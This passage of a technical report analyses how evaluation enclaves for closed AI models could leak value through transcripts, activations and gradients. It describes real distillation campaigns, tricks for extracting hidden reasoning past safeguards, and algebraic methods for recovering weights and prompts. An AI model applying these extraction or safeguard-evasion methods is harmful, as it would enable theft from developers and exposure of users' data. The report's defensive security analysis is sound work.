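The counting bound limits how much of the weights a thief can recover from a given number of bits. It gives little protection against distillation, which doesn't require the weights and can start from a strong public model that already handles English, Python and a good deal of mathematics. That model may lack only a particular behavior, such as checking its work before answering, which it can learn from a few megabytes of examples.

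Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues showed in *s1* (2025) how few examples it can take to copy a model's capabilities. They collected reasoning traces and answers to 59,000 questions from one of Google's Gemini models, then picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They used these to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a public model from Alibaba. Its score on a 30-problem maths competition rose from 26.7% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, one more problem solved, and training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues reached 57.1% on the same competition with 817 examples.

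At 8 KB each, a thousand transcripts take up 8 MB, though long reasoning traces would be several times larger. Either amount fits easily within any data limit that researchers could work under. But the student model in *s1* probably knew most of the relevant mathematics already, and the test covered one narrow skill. Finding the thousand examples also took 59,000 queries.

Training a model on another model's answers can even make it less capable. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a LessWrong post, describes experiments in which several models were trained on other models' responses to general chat prompts. Their abilities often fell, perhaps because they had picked up an unfamiliar style of reasoning and used it badly. A little further training in their original style restored most of the lost ability. A careless distiller could therefore waste many transcripts, though a competent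 one would notice the drop and correct it.

More recent measurements by developers compare types of output. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic trained a student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. The student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming problems. Training on summaries of the reasoning gave a score of 71.8%, or 43 fewer problems solved. OpenAI ran a similar experiment, described in 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), with two students that started from the same base model. The one trained on exact reasoning traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests than the one trained on summaries and final answers.

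These results are good evidence that a student model learns more from raw reasoning than from the summaries customers see. But they don't include the student's score after 100, 1,000 or 10,000 traces, which a developer would need to set a budget. The 2025 maths studies are a better guide to those scores, but they cover only one skill and a fairly small student.

### The campaigns of 2024 to 2026

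Companies that distil models commercially have collected far more than a thousand examples. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewrites |
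| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding, tool use |

The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In its smaller campaign, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which shows that a distiller doesn't always need transcripts. Good grades are valuable in reinforcement learning, where a student model produces its own answers and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. A grade takes up only about a byte, so 150,000 of them would fit in about 150 KB. In an enclave, they would look much like benchmark results. A dishonest researcher could bring in a student's answers disguised as test data,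 have the closed model score them, and export the scores.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI put the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategies. Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the advisory does not explain the discrepancy.

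OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a more specialised attack the same month. The attack targeted "protected reasoning", which OpenAI hides from customers. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, pasted it into another, and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts of this type from 4,000 users. It had found 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it shut the campaign down. OpenAI linked a core group of them to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence.

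### How much distillation explains

The accusers have an interest here because they compete with these companies and want the US government to tighten export controls. They also train on other people's work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported a sceptical reaction to Anthropic's complaint, partly because the company had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case with authors. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the exchanges took place.

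A stronger reply is that distillation is normal practice and explains only part of China's progress. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic also accepts that distillation is a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models.

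Counting exchanges cannot settle this dispute. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, says that the benefits are also uneven. A little data can help enormously with a skill for which a company has no training process of its own, but most distillation is more routine and uses a great many of the teacher model's tokens to clean up existing data and produce a few good examples.

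This helps explain why companies collect millions of exchanges when a thousand examples can improve a skill. They want many skills, including handling long programming tasks, and they probably discard much of what they collect. Sixteen million exchanges is therefore how many these companies could get, and a rival that wants only one ability might need a tiny fraction of that.

### Defences on public services

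A limit on each account does little to stop someone who has thousands of accounts. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 at once, with distillation traffic mixed with ordinary customers' requests. The reseller replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. At four prompts per user, the July attackers would have stayed under almost any individual limit.

Companies therefore look for groups of accounts that behave alike. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. 新智元 reports that OpenAI bans whole networks together, removing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Anthropic has tightened its identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited those routes. Operators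 of an enclave that admits outside researchers should expect some fraudulent applicants too.

Some signs of distillation also appear in honest research. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts about a few valuable abilities, and a careful evaluation of a model's hacking skills would produce the same pattern. An enclave's operators can more easily tell the two apart because they know who the researchers are and what they are supposed to be studying.

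Hiding a model's reasoning reduces how much someone copying it can learn from each query. Customers usually get a summary, and developers have worked to block ways of extracting the original. Anthropic has stopped new accounts from editing the context around a stored piece of reasoning on several models, and applies the rule to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

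A distiller can get around this by asking the model for an imitation of its reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts told Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. These steps may differ from the hidden reasoning but could still teach a student model how to work through a problem.

O'Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning because it is often the first sign that an automated task is going wrong. Safety researchers need it for similar reasons, as Apollo's experiment on o3 showed. An enclave can let them read and edit the original reasoning without exporting it, so hiding reasoning is much less of a problem for them than for ordinary customers.

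The last defence is to make the outputs themselves worse for training. The three agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, and in February Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make outputs less useful to distillers without bothering legitimate customers. One way to do this is to estimate how much each possible next token would help a stand-in student, then make the helpful ones less likely:

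z′ᵢ = zᵢ − λbᵢ

Here zᵢ is the original logit, bᵢ is the estimated training value of token i, and λ sets the strength of the change. If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and only the first would help a student (b₁ = 1, b₂ = b₃ = 0), then setting λ to 1 makes the new logits 1, 1 and 0. The first token's probability falls from 67% to 42%. The student learns less, but the model also chooses its best token less often. A smaller λ degrades the answer less but gives less protection.

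According to the same advisory, the Chinese companies use quality tests that detect such tampering. A customer whom the developer wrongly suspects of distillation also gets worse answers without knowing why.

Altered outputs are a particularly poor fit for an enclave, because researchers would be measuring the alteration along with the model. An evaluator might conclude that a model reasons badly when the developer had only disguised its reasoning. The attestation should therefore confirm that no system is altering the outputs, or researchers should measure unaltered outputs and export altered transcripts only as illustrations, marked as such.

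### Anthropic's claim of a 90 to 99% cut

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that, on early evidence, its new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the underlying figure, a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

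Besides the rule on stored reasoning, Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract that reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged them for some requests that its safeguards block. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but an honest customer whose request is blocked by mistake may also be charged. 许 adds that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers.

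Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* explains that the reported reduction relies on Anthropic's own estimates of how many reasoning tokens distillers extracted. Anthropic could count only the extraction it detected, so if a campaign changed its methods and escaped notice, extraction would appear to have fallen. The figure also covers only reasoning, and distillers may still be collecting ordinary answers. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat the whole system, and that it does not know how long the results will last.

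Even a real 99% cut might leave a distiller with enough outputs. Someone who had been collecting a million reasoning traces would still get 10,000, ten times the number in the *s1* experiment. The cut would do much more to slow a company trying to copy many abilities at once, which seems to be the purpose of the large campaigns.

### One researcher with 5,000 transcripts

Suppose a researcher exports 5,000 transcripts, each 2,000 tokens long. They contain 10 million tokens and take up 40 MB, less than half of the 104 MB monthly allowance calculated for each of 20 teams. The table compares them with other collections, but the ratios are rough because the exchanges vary in length.

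| Collection | Outputs or exchanges | Compared with 5,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| *s1* training set | 1,000 | One-fifth |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University's set | About 5,000 | The same |
| Prompts in OpenAI's two-day count | 16,000 | 3 times |
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | Over 150,000 | 30 times |
| Moonshot's exchanges with Claude | Over 3.4 million | 680 times |
| MiniMax's exchanges with Claude | Over 13 million | 2,600 times |

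The Shanghai example comes from a 2024 paper described in AsiaOne's story. The university's researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on these examples. An export of 5,000 transcripts is tiny compared with a commercial campaign, but research teams have considered a set of that size worth training on.

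If the model is already on sale, exporting 10 million tokens of its ordinary answers adds little risk, because a customer could buy the same number for $500 at an illustrative price of $50 per million. A rival would have little reason to plant someone in a research programme, under their real name and with every export on record, when an account opened under a false name could collect the same material in days. Strict limits on transcripts of these answers would therefore burden researchers without doing much to prevent distillation.

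That argument holds only if the enclave releases what customers get. It fails for raw reasoning, which developers work hard to hide on their public services, and for logits that the public interface does not provide. If Anthropic's results hold generally, 5,000 full reasoning traces would be worth noticeably more to a rival than 5,000 summaries.

### Setting a query budget

Query budgets should work better in an enclave than on a public service, because a researcher cannot easily pose as 20,000 different people. But it is hard to set the budgets low enough to prevent copying. If 20 teams each exported 5,000 transcripts and shared them, they would have 100,000, two-thirds the number of exchanges DeepSeek had with Claude. A budget of 500 per team would reduce the total to 10,000, which is still enough to improve a model at one or more skills.

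It helps to keep separate counts of the prompts researchers run and the outputs they export. A limit too low for AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would make the enclave much less useful. With separate counts, a researcher could run all 12,000 but export only the overall score and 200 example transcripts.

The *s1* results suggest letting the enclave pick those examples at random. A thousand carefully chosen traces raised the student's score by 23 points, but a random thousand raised it by only 10. A random sample also gives readers a fairer picture of the model's behaviour. Random selection would work poorly for exploratory research, where the strangest transcripts are often the most informative, so researchers would need a small extra allowance for transcripts they choose themselves.

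A limit on total output would not stop researchers from misusing the model as a grader, because each exported score contains so little data. The enclave should also limit how many answers from outside the enclave the model may grade, or release grades only as averages. An average over 1,000 answers is usually enough for an evaluation but much less useful for reinforcement learning, which requires information about which answers were good.

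Rate limits add less protection. Spreading 5,000 transcripts over a year would delay a rival, which matters for a new model, but the full set would be just as useful for training. A limit on the total number of transcripts from each model version works better than a daily cap, for the same reason that data limits need a lifetime total.

### Unreleased models and versions without safeguards

Before a model goes on sale, rivals cannot buy its outputs, so an enclave's transcripts may be the only ones available outside the company. The transcripts would be most valuable in the same period when outside evaluators want to test the model. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which shows how eagerly distillers pursue the latest version. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each new generation of American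 models they distil.

These transcripts become less valuable once the model is public, because customers can then obtain similar ones. An enclave could therefore release scores immediately and hold most transcripts until launch. Evaluators could still publish a warning before launch, supported by a few examples. If the developer decides not to release the model, releasing the transcripts would require a separate decision.

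Waiting does not solve the problem for versions without safeguards, which developers build for testing but may never sell. OpenAI said the models involved in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, both with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation. Transcripts from such a test could contain working attacks that the public version would refuse to write. Anyone who read the transcripts could use those attacks, and a student model trained on them could learn to produce more.

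OpenAI's finding that exact reasoning improved a student model's cybersecurity scores makes this worse. Transcripts of a thousand successful attacks, with full reasoning, would fit in a small file and might be a very effective training set. If a model version is unreleased and has no safeguards, the comparison with the public interface gives no reassurance. In that case, the enclave should export grades averaged over many tasks and let other approved evaluators read the transcripts inside.

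## What activations, probes and other interpretability data reveal

Interpretability researchers want to export activations and other internal data as well as transcripts, because a model's activations can show something that isn't apparent from its text. The table lists the usual exports in rough order of how much they disclose about the example model. The sparse autoencoder and the transcoder, two kinds of small network trained on activations, each have 131,072 features, eight times the model's width.

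| Export | Size | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | A few bytes per layer | The number of layers, if there is a score for each |
| Probe or steering direction | 33 KB | The exact width and one direction the model uses |
| Labelled examples for 1,000 features | 12 MB | Some concepts the model represents |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8.6 GB | The width and the arrangement of one layer's activations |
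| One layer's activations for 1,000 transcripts | 66 GB | The width, the input text and sometimes weights |
| Transcoder | 8.6 GB | Roughly what part of a layer computes |

### Scores, directions and features

A probe's accuracy score reveals almost nothing about the weights by itself. But researchers often test a probe at every layer and plot the results, so anyone who sees the plot can find the number of layers by counting the points. Researchers can hide this number by reporting accuracy at ten evenly spaced depths instead.

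A probe or steering direction reveals the model's width, because it contains one number per activation. What else it reveals depends on how the researcher made it. A direction averaged over thousands of prompts is a coarse summary of one property. But if the researcher uses only one prompt on each side, v = mean(h_test) − mean(h_real) is the difference between two raw lists of activations, and several thousand such directions would amount to a collection of raw activations. Linear probes carry the same risk, because if a probe's weights start at zero, its trained weights are a weighted sum of the activations in its training data.

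An enclave that releases directions should therefore require a minimum number of prompts behind each one, perhaps 1,000. It should also refuse averages over nearly identical sets. Someone with the average for 1,000 prompts, and another for the same prompts plus one more, can calculate the extra prompt's activations:

h = 1001 · mean₁₀₀₁ − 1000 · mean₁₀₀₀

Rounding makes the answer less accurate, since the subtraction magnifies errors about a thousandfold.

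A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

Training pushes most of the strengths f towards zero, so each direction v tends to stand for something recognisable, such as a city or an insult. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by reading the passages where it is strongest. They have scaled the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*).

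Labelled examples show text and how strongly the feature activates on each token, so they don't reveal the feature directions or the width. Twenty passages of 100 tokens are about 12 KB per feature. The main risk is that the passages could come from customers' conversations or confidential tests, which researchers can avoid by using public text.

The dictionary reveals more, because its directions and encoder together show which concepts the model separates and which it places close together. They don't contain the weights that compute those concepts, so a rival couldn't run the dictionary as a model. The directions take up 4.3 GB, and the encoder that calculates the strengths takes up another 4.3 GB, so a team limited to 104 MB a month would need nearly seven years to export both.

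Activations can also reveal which model another was derived from. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, trained small autoencoders on the activations of three public models and used them to identify, almost perfectly, which of the three another model derived from. This would matter to a developer that had built on a public model without disclosing it, because a thief who knew the starting point would need to steal only the difference between the two models' weights.

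### Solving for a matrix of weights

Raw activations can give away weights when they come from both sides of a matrix. Suppose a researcher records n input lists and the n output lists that a weight matrix W produces from them. Set side by side, they form two matrices, X and Y, with

Y = WX

If the number of inputs equals the width and all of them are independent, X has an inverse, and

W = YX⁻¹

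With more inputs than that, least squares gives the best fit:

W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

For example, suppose a two-by-two matrix W turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and (1, −1) into (1, −3). Adding the two outputs and halving the result gives (2, 0), the first column of W. Subtracting the second output from the first and halving the result gives (1, 3), the second column.

A square matrix W in the example model has 16,384 rows and columns, so solving for it by regression takes 16,384 output lists of 16,384 numbers each, or 537 MB at two bytes per number. W contains as many numbers but takes up only 268 MB, because the model stores each weight in one byte. Regression therefore doesn't get around the counting bound on stolen weights, and 537 MB of outputs yields less than 0.03% of the example model.

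The thief also needs the inputs, which doubles the amount of data to export unless the inputs are already known. Steering can let the thief choose the inputs, so they don't need to be exported. If the interface lets a researcher insert a list with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere directly before the matrix W, the output is one column of W, so the thief can read those weights without doing any algebra.

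As with logits, the exports needed for regression look like honest research. Nine transcripts of 2,000 tokens could supply enough output lists, but the thief would probably need more, because data from ordinary text varies much more in some directions than in others, and rounding obscures the weak ones. Even a smaller export of a thousand independent pairs shows how W acts on about 6% of the possible directions.

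### Nonlinear layers, normalisation and experts

Much of a transformer layer is not a single matrix. Its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately after attention, usually computes

y = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where φ is a nonlinear function. Regression from x to y fails because φ comes between the two matrices. If the interface also releases the inner list φ(W₁x + b₁), however, regression recovers W₂ and b₂. With ReLU it recovers W₁ as well, one row at a time, from the tokens for which that neuron is above zero.

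An attacker who cannot see the inner list has to find W₁ some other way. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) used the corners of ReLU to recover the first layer of a two-layer network, then solved for the second by least squares. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) extends the idea to functions without corners. Each neuron bends the output only along its own direction w, so the curvature of any output, at any input, has the form

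H = c₁w₁w₁ᵀ + c₂w₂w₂ᵀ + …

The coefficients c change from one measurement to the next, but the directions stay the same, so an attacker can separate them. On vision transformers, the attack recovered the neurons' directions from 16 such measurements, with an average alignment of 0.92 for one common function and 0.94 for another (1 is perfect). The attack needs chosen inputs and the raw output of the feed-forward part alone.

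The risk of weight extraction therefore depends heavily on which activations an interface exposes. The residual stream, which carries activations from layer to layer, mixes the feed-forward output with the attention output and the layer's input. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) notes that methods requiring separate responses from attention or the feed-forward part do not work directly on a complete block. An interface limited to the residual stream is thus considerably safer than one that exposes the input and output of every matrix, but not completely safe, because researchers have already recovered small complete blocks.

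Normalisation offers less protection. The common kind, RMSNorm, divides a list of activations by its typical size and multiplies each entry by its own learned number g. Someone who has the original list can do the division, then use regression to recover W with the numbers g folded into it, which works just as well as the original matrix.

Many large models also use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Data from a token contains no information about the experts that the router didn't send it to. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) explains that recovering every expert would require enough inputs from each routing region and a consistent way to match the recovered experts to the real ones. For a layer with 64 experts, even if each expert were only a single square matrix, solving for all of them would take at least 34 GB of outputs, which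 is 64 times as much as for one, and more if some experts were rarely used.

### Transcoders

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a layer, usually its feed-forward part, from the input. Researchers use transcoders to trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. For this to work, a transcoder has to imitate the layer reasonably well, so it reveals more than a sparse autoencoder does.

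*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) notes that a model can agree with another on a test set without sharing its weights, and that accurately recovered weights may not make a useful model. A thief with transcoders for every layer would still lack the attention weights, and the transcoders' small errors would accumulate from layer to layer. But a competitor might learn a good deal about how the model works from even one transcoder.

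Transcoders save a thief little space. If the example model had 100 equal layers, each would take up 10 GB, compared with 8.6 GB for the transcoder. Five transcoders of that size would fit within a lifetime export limit of 50 GB. It would be safer for researchers to train and study transcoders inside the enclave, then export only a diagram of the few dozen features involved in a particular answer.

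### Evidence from published research

No published study appears to have measured how much a model's weights leak through released probes, steering directions, sparse autoencoders or transcoders. The closest work assumes more access than these releases give. *Extraction meets Distillation* rebuilds a network using hidden activations, gradients and the true weights of earlier layers, and calls this "assisted" extraction. Li, Wang and colleagues recovered weights from activations exposed in a system for running models privately, not from files released by interpretability researchers.

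Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly easily on a public model by giving an attacker its dictionaries and transcoders but not its weights, then measuring how many weights the attacker could predict better than chance. Until someone does this, developers have to rely on arguments like the regression above, which show what is possible but not how well it works on the compressed, imperfect artefacts that researchers release.

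Developers' publications give some indication of what they consider safe to release. Anthropic has published research on emotion concepts in a language model and on an internal "workspace" where Claude holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning Claude's activations into text. When the researchers announced the method in the LessWrong post *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they released their training code, along with trained autoencoders for popular open models.

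Anthropic therefore seems comfortable publishing findings and short descriptions of a closed model's activations. This is only weak evidence that such exports are safe in general, because the company chooses what to publish and can check each example first. Releasing trained tools only for open models also doesn't prove that Anthropic considers Claude's versions dangerous, since people who can't obtain Claude's activations would have little use for a tool that reads them.

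### Recovering the prompt

Activations can also reveal the text that produced them. This mainly threatens evaluators, because the developer has the weights and could use them to recover secret test questions from exported activations.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, under ordinary training conditions, two different prompts almost never produce the same final activations. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no matches. Their recovery method uses the fact that a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it:

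1. Run the model on a candidate for the first token and compare the result with the exported activations.
2. Try other candidates until one matches, using gradients to choose the likeliest ones.
3. Keep that token and repeat the process for the next position.

On the small model GPT-2, the method recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, taking about 28 seconds each on average. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts with a slower method. Its errors were mostly in common function words, and it recovered the words that carried the meaning almost perfectly. A partial recovery of an evaluator's question would probably have similar errors and still show the developer what the question was about.

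Longer prompts can also be recovered from activations. Dong and colleagues recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a token-matching score of 86.9 out of 100. They also trained a translation model to turn activations back into text without using the Llama model's weights. This method scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens but worked poorly on programming prompts, which differed from its training data. They consider the case of a dishonest safety auditor who saves activations and later recovers users' conversations from them. An enclave that lets researchers study real customers' data would face this risk.

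Releasing activations only from later layers doesn't prevent prompt recovery. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) found early layers more vulnerable, but Nikolaou and colleagues needed only slightly more time to recover prompts from the last layers than from the first. Recovering prompts from logits is harder. The best method in *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens from them.

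Even a record of which experts processed each token can reveal the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied a 20-billion-parameter model that picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. They estimated that these choices carry at most 206 bits per token, while identifying one of the model's 201,088 possible tokens takes only 17.6. Their decoder, trained on expert records for 100 million tokens of known text, recovered 91.2% of tokens in 32-token passages. A developer could easily generate such training data from its own model. Pour Demain's proposed enclave would give evaluators these expert records, so an airlock should treat them as confidential text.

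An evaluator who wants to keep questions secret should therefore not let the developer inspect exported activations. An independent reviewer could inspect them instead, or the developer could count the bytes in an encrypted file. Publishing the activations later would expose the questions.

Releasing activations for only the last token of each prompt would make the prompts harder to recover. In principle these activations identify the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient recovery method to future work. A developer could still check a guess, such as a suspected test question, by running it through the model and looking for matching activations.

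### Safer forms of export

Researchers can often export less data and still get the result they need. The table compares some options for one layer and one 2,000-token transcript, whose raw activations take up 66 MB.

| Form | Size | Main cost to research |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from a probe kept inside | 4 KB | Outsiders cannot examine the probe or retrain it |
| Average over the transcript | 33 KB | Brief or unusual events disappear |
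| Projection to 50 values per token | 200 KB | Properties outside those 50 directions are lost |
| Text description of every token's activations | 800 KB | Descriptions can be wrong or incomplete |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 16 MB | Weak signals and small differences become harder to find |

A probe that stays inside the enclave is the best choice when researchers know what they want to detect. Probe scores can still leak activations if a researcher supplies many probes. Each score is a weighted sum of activations, so 16,384 independent probes applied to one token reveal all of that token's activations. The enclave can prevent this by limiting the number of probes per token, or by releasing only the share of transcripts that a probe flags.

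Researchers could also compare models using a table of how similar the activations are for every pair among 1,000 prompts, which would contain about 500,000 numbers, or 1 MB. Two companies could compare their tables without exchanging activations, even if their models had different widths. A table of exact dot products reveals how the activations lie relative to one another, but not the axes the model uses. It would also reveal the model's width if the number of prompts exceeded the width, so the enclave should keep the number of prompts well below it.

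Projection multiplies each list of activations by a matrix P with far fewer rows than columns. If y = Wx, the thief sees PWx and can recover only PW. If P has 50 rows, PW has 0.3% as many entries as W. The enclave must use the same P for everyone, because a thief who could choose a new P each time could recover all of W with only 328 of them.

Projection is less reliable at hiding prompts. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, give an upper limit on how much information about a token can survive:

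I ≤ r log₂(2B/ε)

Here r is the number of values kept, B is the largest size a value can have, and ε is the precision. Fifty values at 16 bits allow 800 bits, far more than the 17.6 needed to identify a token in the example model's vocabulary, so a small projection isn't necessarily private. Noorbakhsh and colleagues had to train their projections to discard sensitive words, which cut attackers' recovery of those words by 15 to 35%. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used projection to compress whole lists of next-token probabilities without losing any information. This is possible because the lists vary in only as many directions as the model's hidden state has dimensions.

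Reversibly scrambling activations doesn't remove the information in them. When Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested a defence that added learned changes to the activations, the attacker used to train the defence recovered only about half the tokens. A new attacker trained on the altered activations recovered more than 85%.

Coarse rounding removes information, but possibly not enough. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that their method still works if the error is less than half the distance between the activations of the two most similar candidate tokens. They also recovered prompts from models with weights rounded to 4 bits, as did Dong and colleagues, but neither group tested rounding the exported activations themselves. Rounding mainly forces a thief who uses regression to collect more data, because the errors tend to average out.

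Adding random noise to activations may be more practical in an enclave than existing tests suggest. Dong and colleagues found that noise strong enough to stop prompt recovery also ruined the model's answers, but their tests fed the noisy activations back into the model. An enclave could add noise only to the exported copy, which wouldn't affect the model's answers. Only the pattern under study would then have to survive the noise, and it might if researchers average over thousands of prompts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

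Text descriptions are the most useful of these forms for exploratory work, because researchers can read them without knowing in advance what to look for. In a test described in Anthropic's LessWrong post, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better when they had such descriptions. But a description may repeat the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes training versions of two public models to reconstruct the original text from activations. Evaluators who keep their questions secret from the developer should therefore keep the descriptions secret too.

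## What gradients and fine-tuned adapters reveal

Computing a gradient involves passing a signal backwards through the model's weight matrices, so gradients can reveal weights that activations alone would not. Researchers use gradients to find which words in a prompt mattered, to search for hidden triggers and to fine-tune models. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a file built from thousands of gradients, which researchers may also want to export.

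### Input gradients

An input gradient measures how fast a model's output changes as each number in its input changes. For a linear model,

f(x) = w · x

raising the first input slightly raises the output by w₁ times as much, so the gradient is simply w. One gradient gives away the whole model, whatever the input.

The last step of a language model is linear, so the gradient of a token's logit with respect to the final activations is that token's row of the output matrix. Logits alone reveal this matrix only up to an unknown transformation, G. A thief who also had the gradients for 16,384 suitable tokens, about 537 MB for the example model, could solve for G and recover the matrix exactly. An enclave should therefore not release gradients with respect to the final activations.

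In a network with two layers, the gradient depends on the input, but only through which neurons are on. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied ReLU networks of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(0, Aᵢ · x)

The gradient here is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the neurons that are on. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons,

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂) + 3 · max(0, x₁ − x₂)

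At (1, 0) both neurons are on, and the gradient is (4, −1). At (0, 1) only the first is on, and the gradient is (1, 2). The difference, (3, −3), is the second neuron's weights multiplied by 3.

The attack finds two very close points with different gradients, using the same interval-halving search as the 2020 attack on ReLU networks. Usually only one neuron has switched on or off between them, so the difference in gradients gives that neuron's weights, apart from the sign. After finding every neuron, the attacker works out the signs by solving a set of linear equations. Milli and colleagues proved that extracting a network with h neurons takes on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of inputs. An attacker who saw only outputs would need roughly d times as many queries, where d is the number of inputs.

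Their proof covers only two-layer networks, and they left deeper ones as an open question. For deeper networks they used a cruder method, training a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. On handwritten digits, copying a small convolutional network took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. For two larger image models, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the queries needed only about tenfold. The copies matched the originals' accuracy to some degree but did not necessarily have the same weights, and none of the models was a transformer.

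Releasing gradients can reduce the number of queries needed while increasing the amount of data exported. In the VGG11 test, each gradient contained 3,072 numbers, one for each number in the input photograph, while the model's ordinary output was ten scores. Using gradients therefore took a tenth as many queries but exported about 30 times as much data. An enclave that releases input gradients should rely more on its data limit and less on its query budget.

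Milli and colleagues tried smoothing the gradients by averaging each one over many slightly altered copies of the input, a common way to make explanations clearer, but this made practically no difference to how well the attack worked. Exporting only one score per token, such as the size of its gradient, protects the model better and still shows which words mattered.

### Weight gradients

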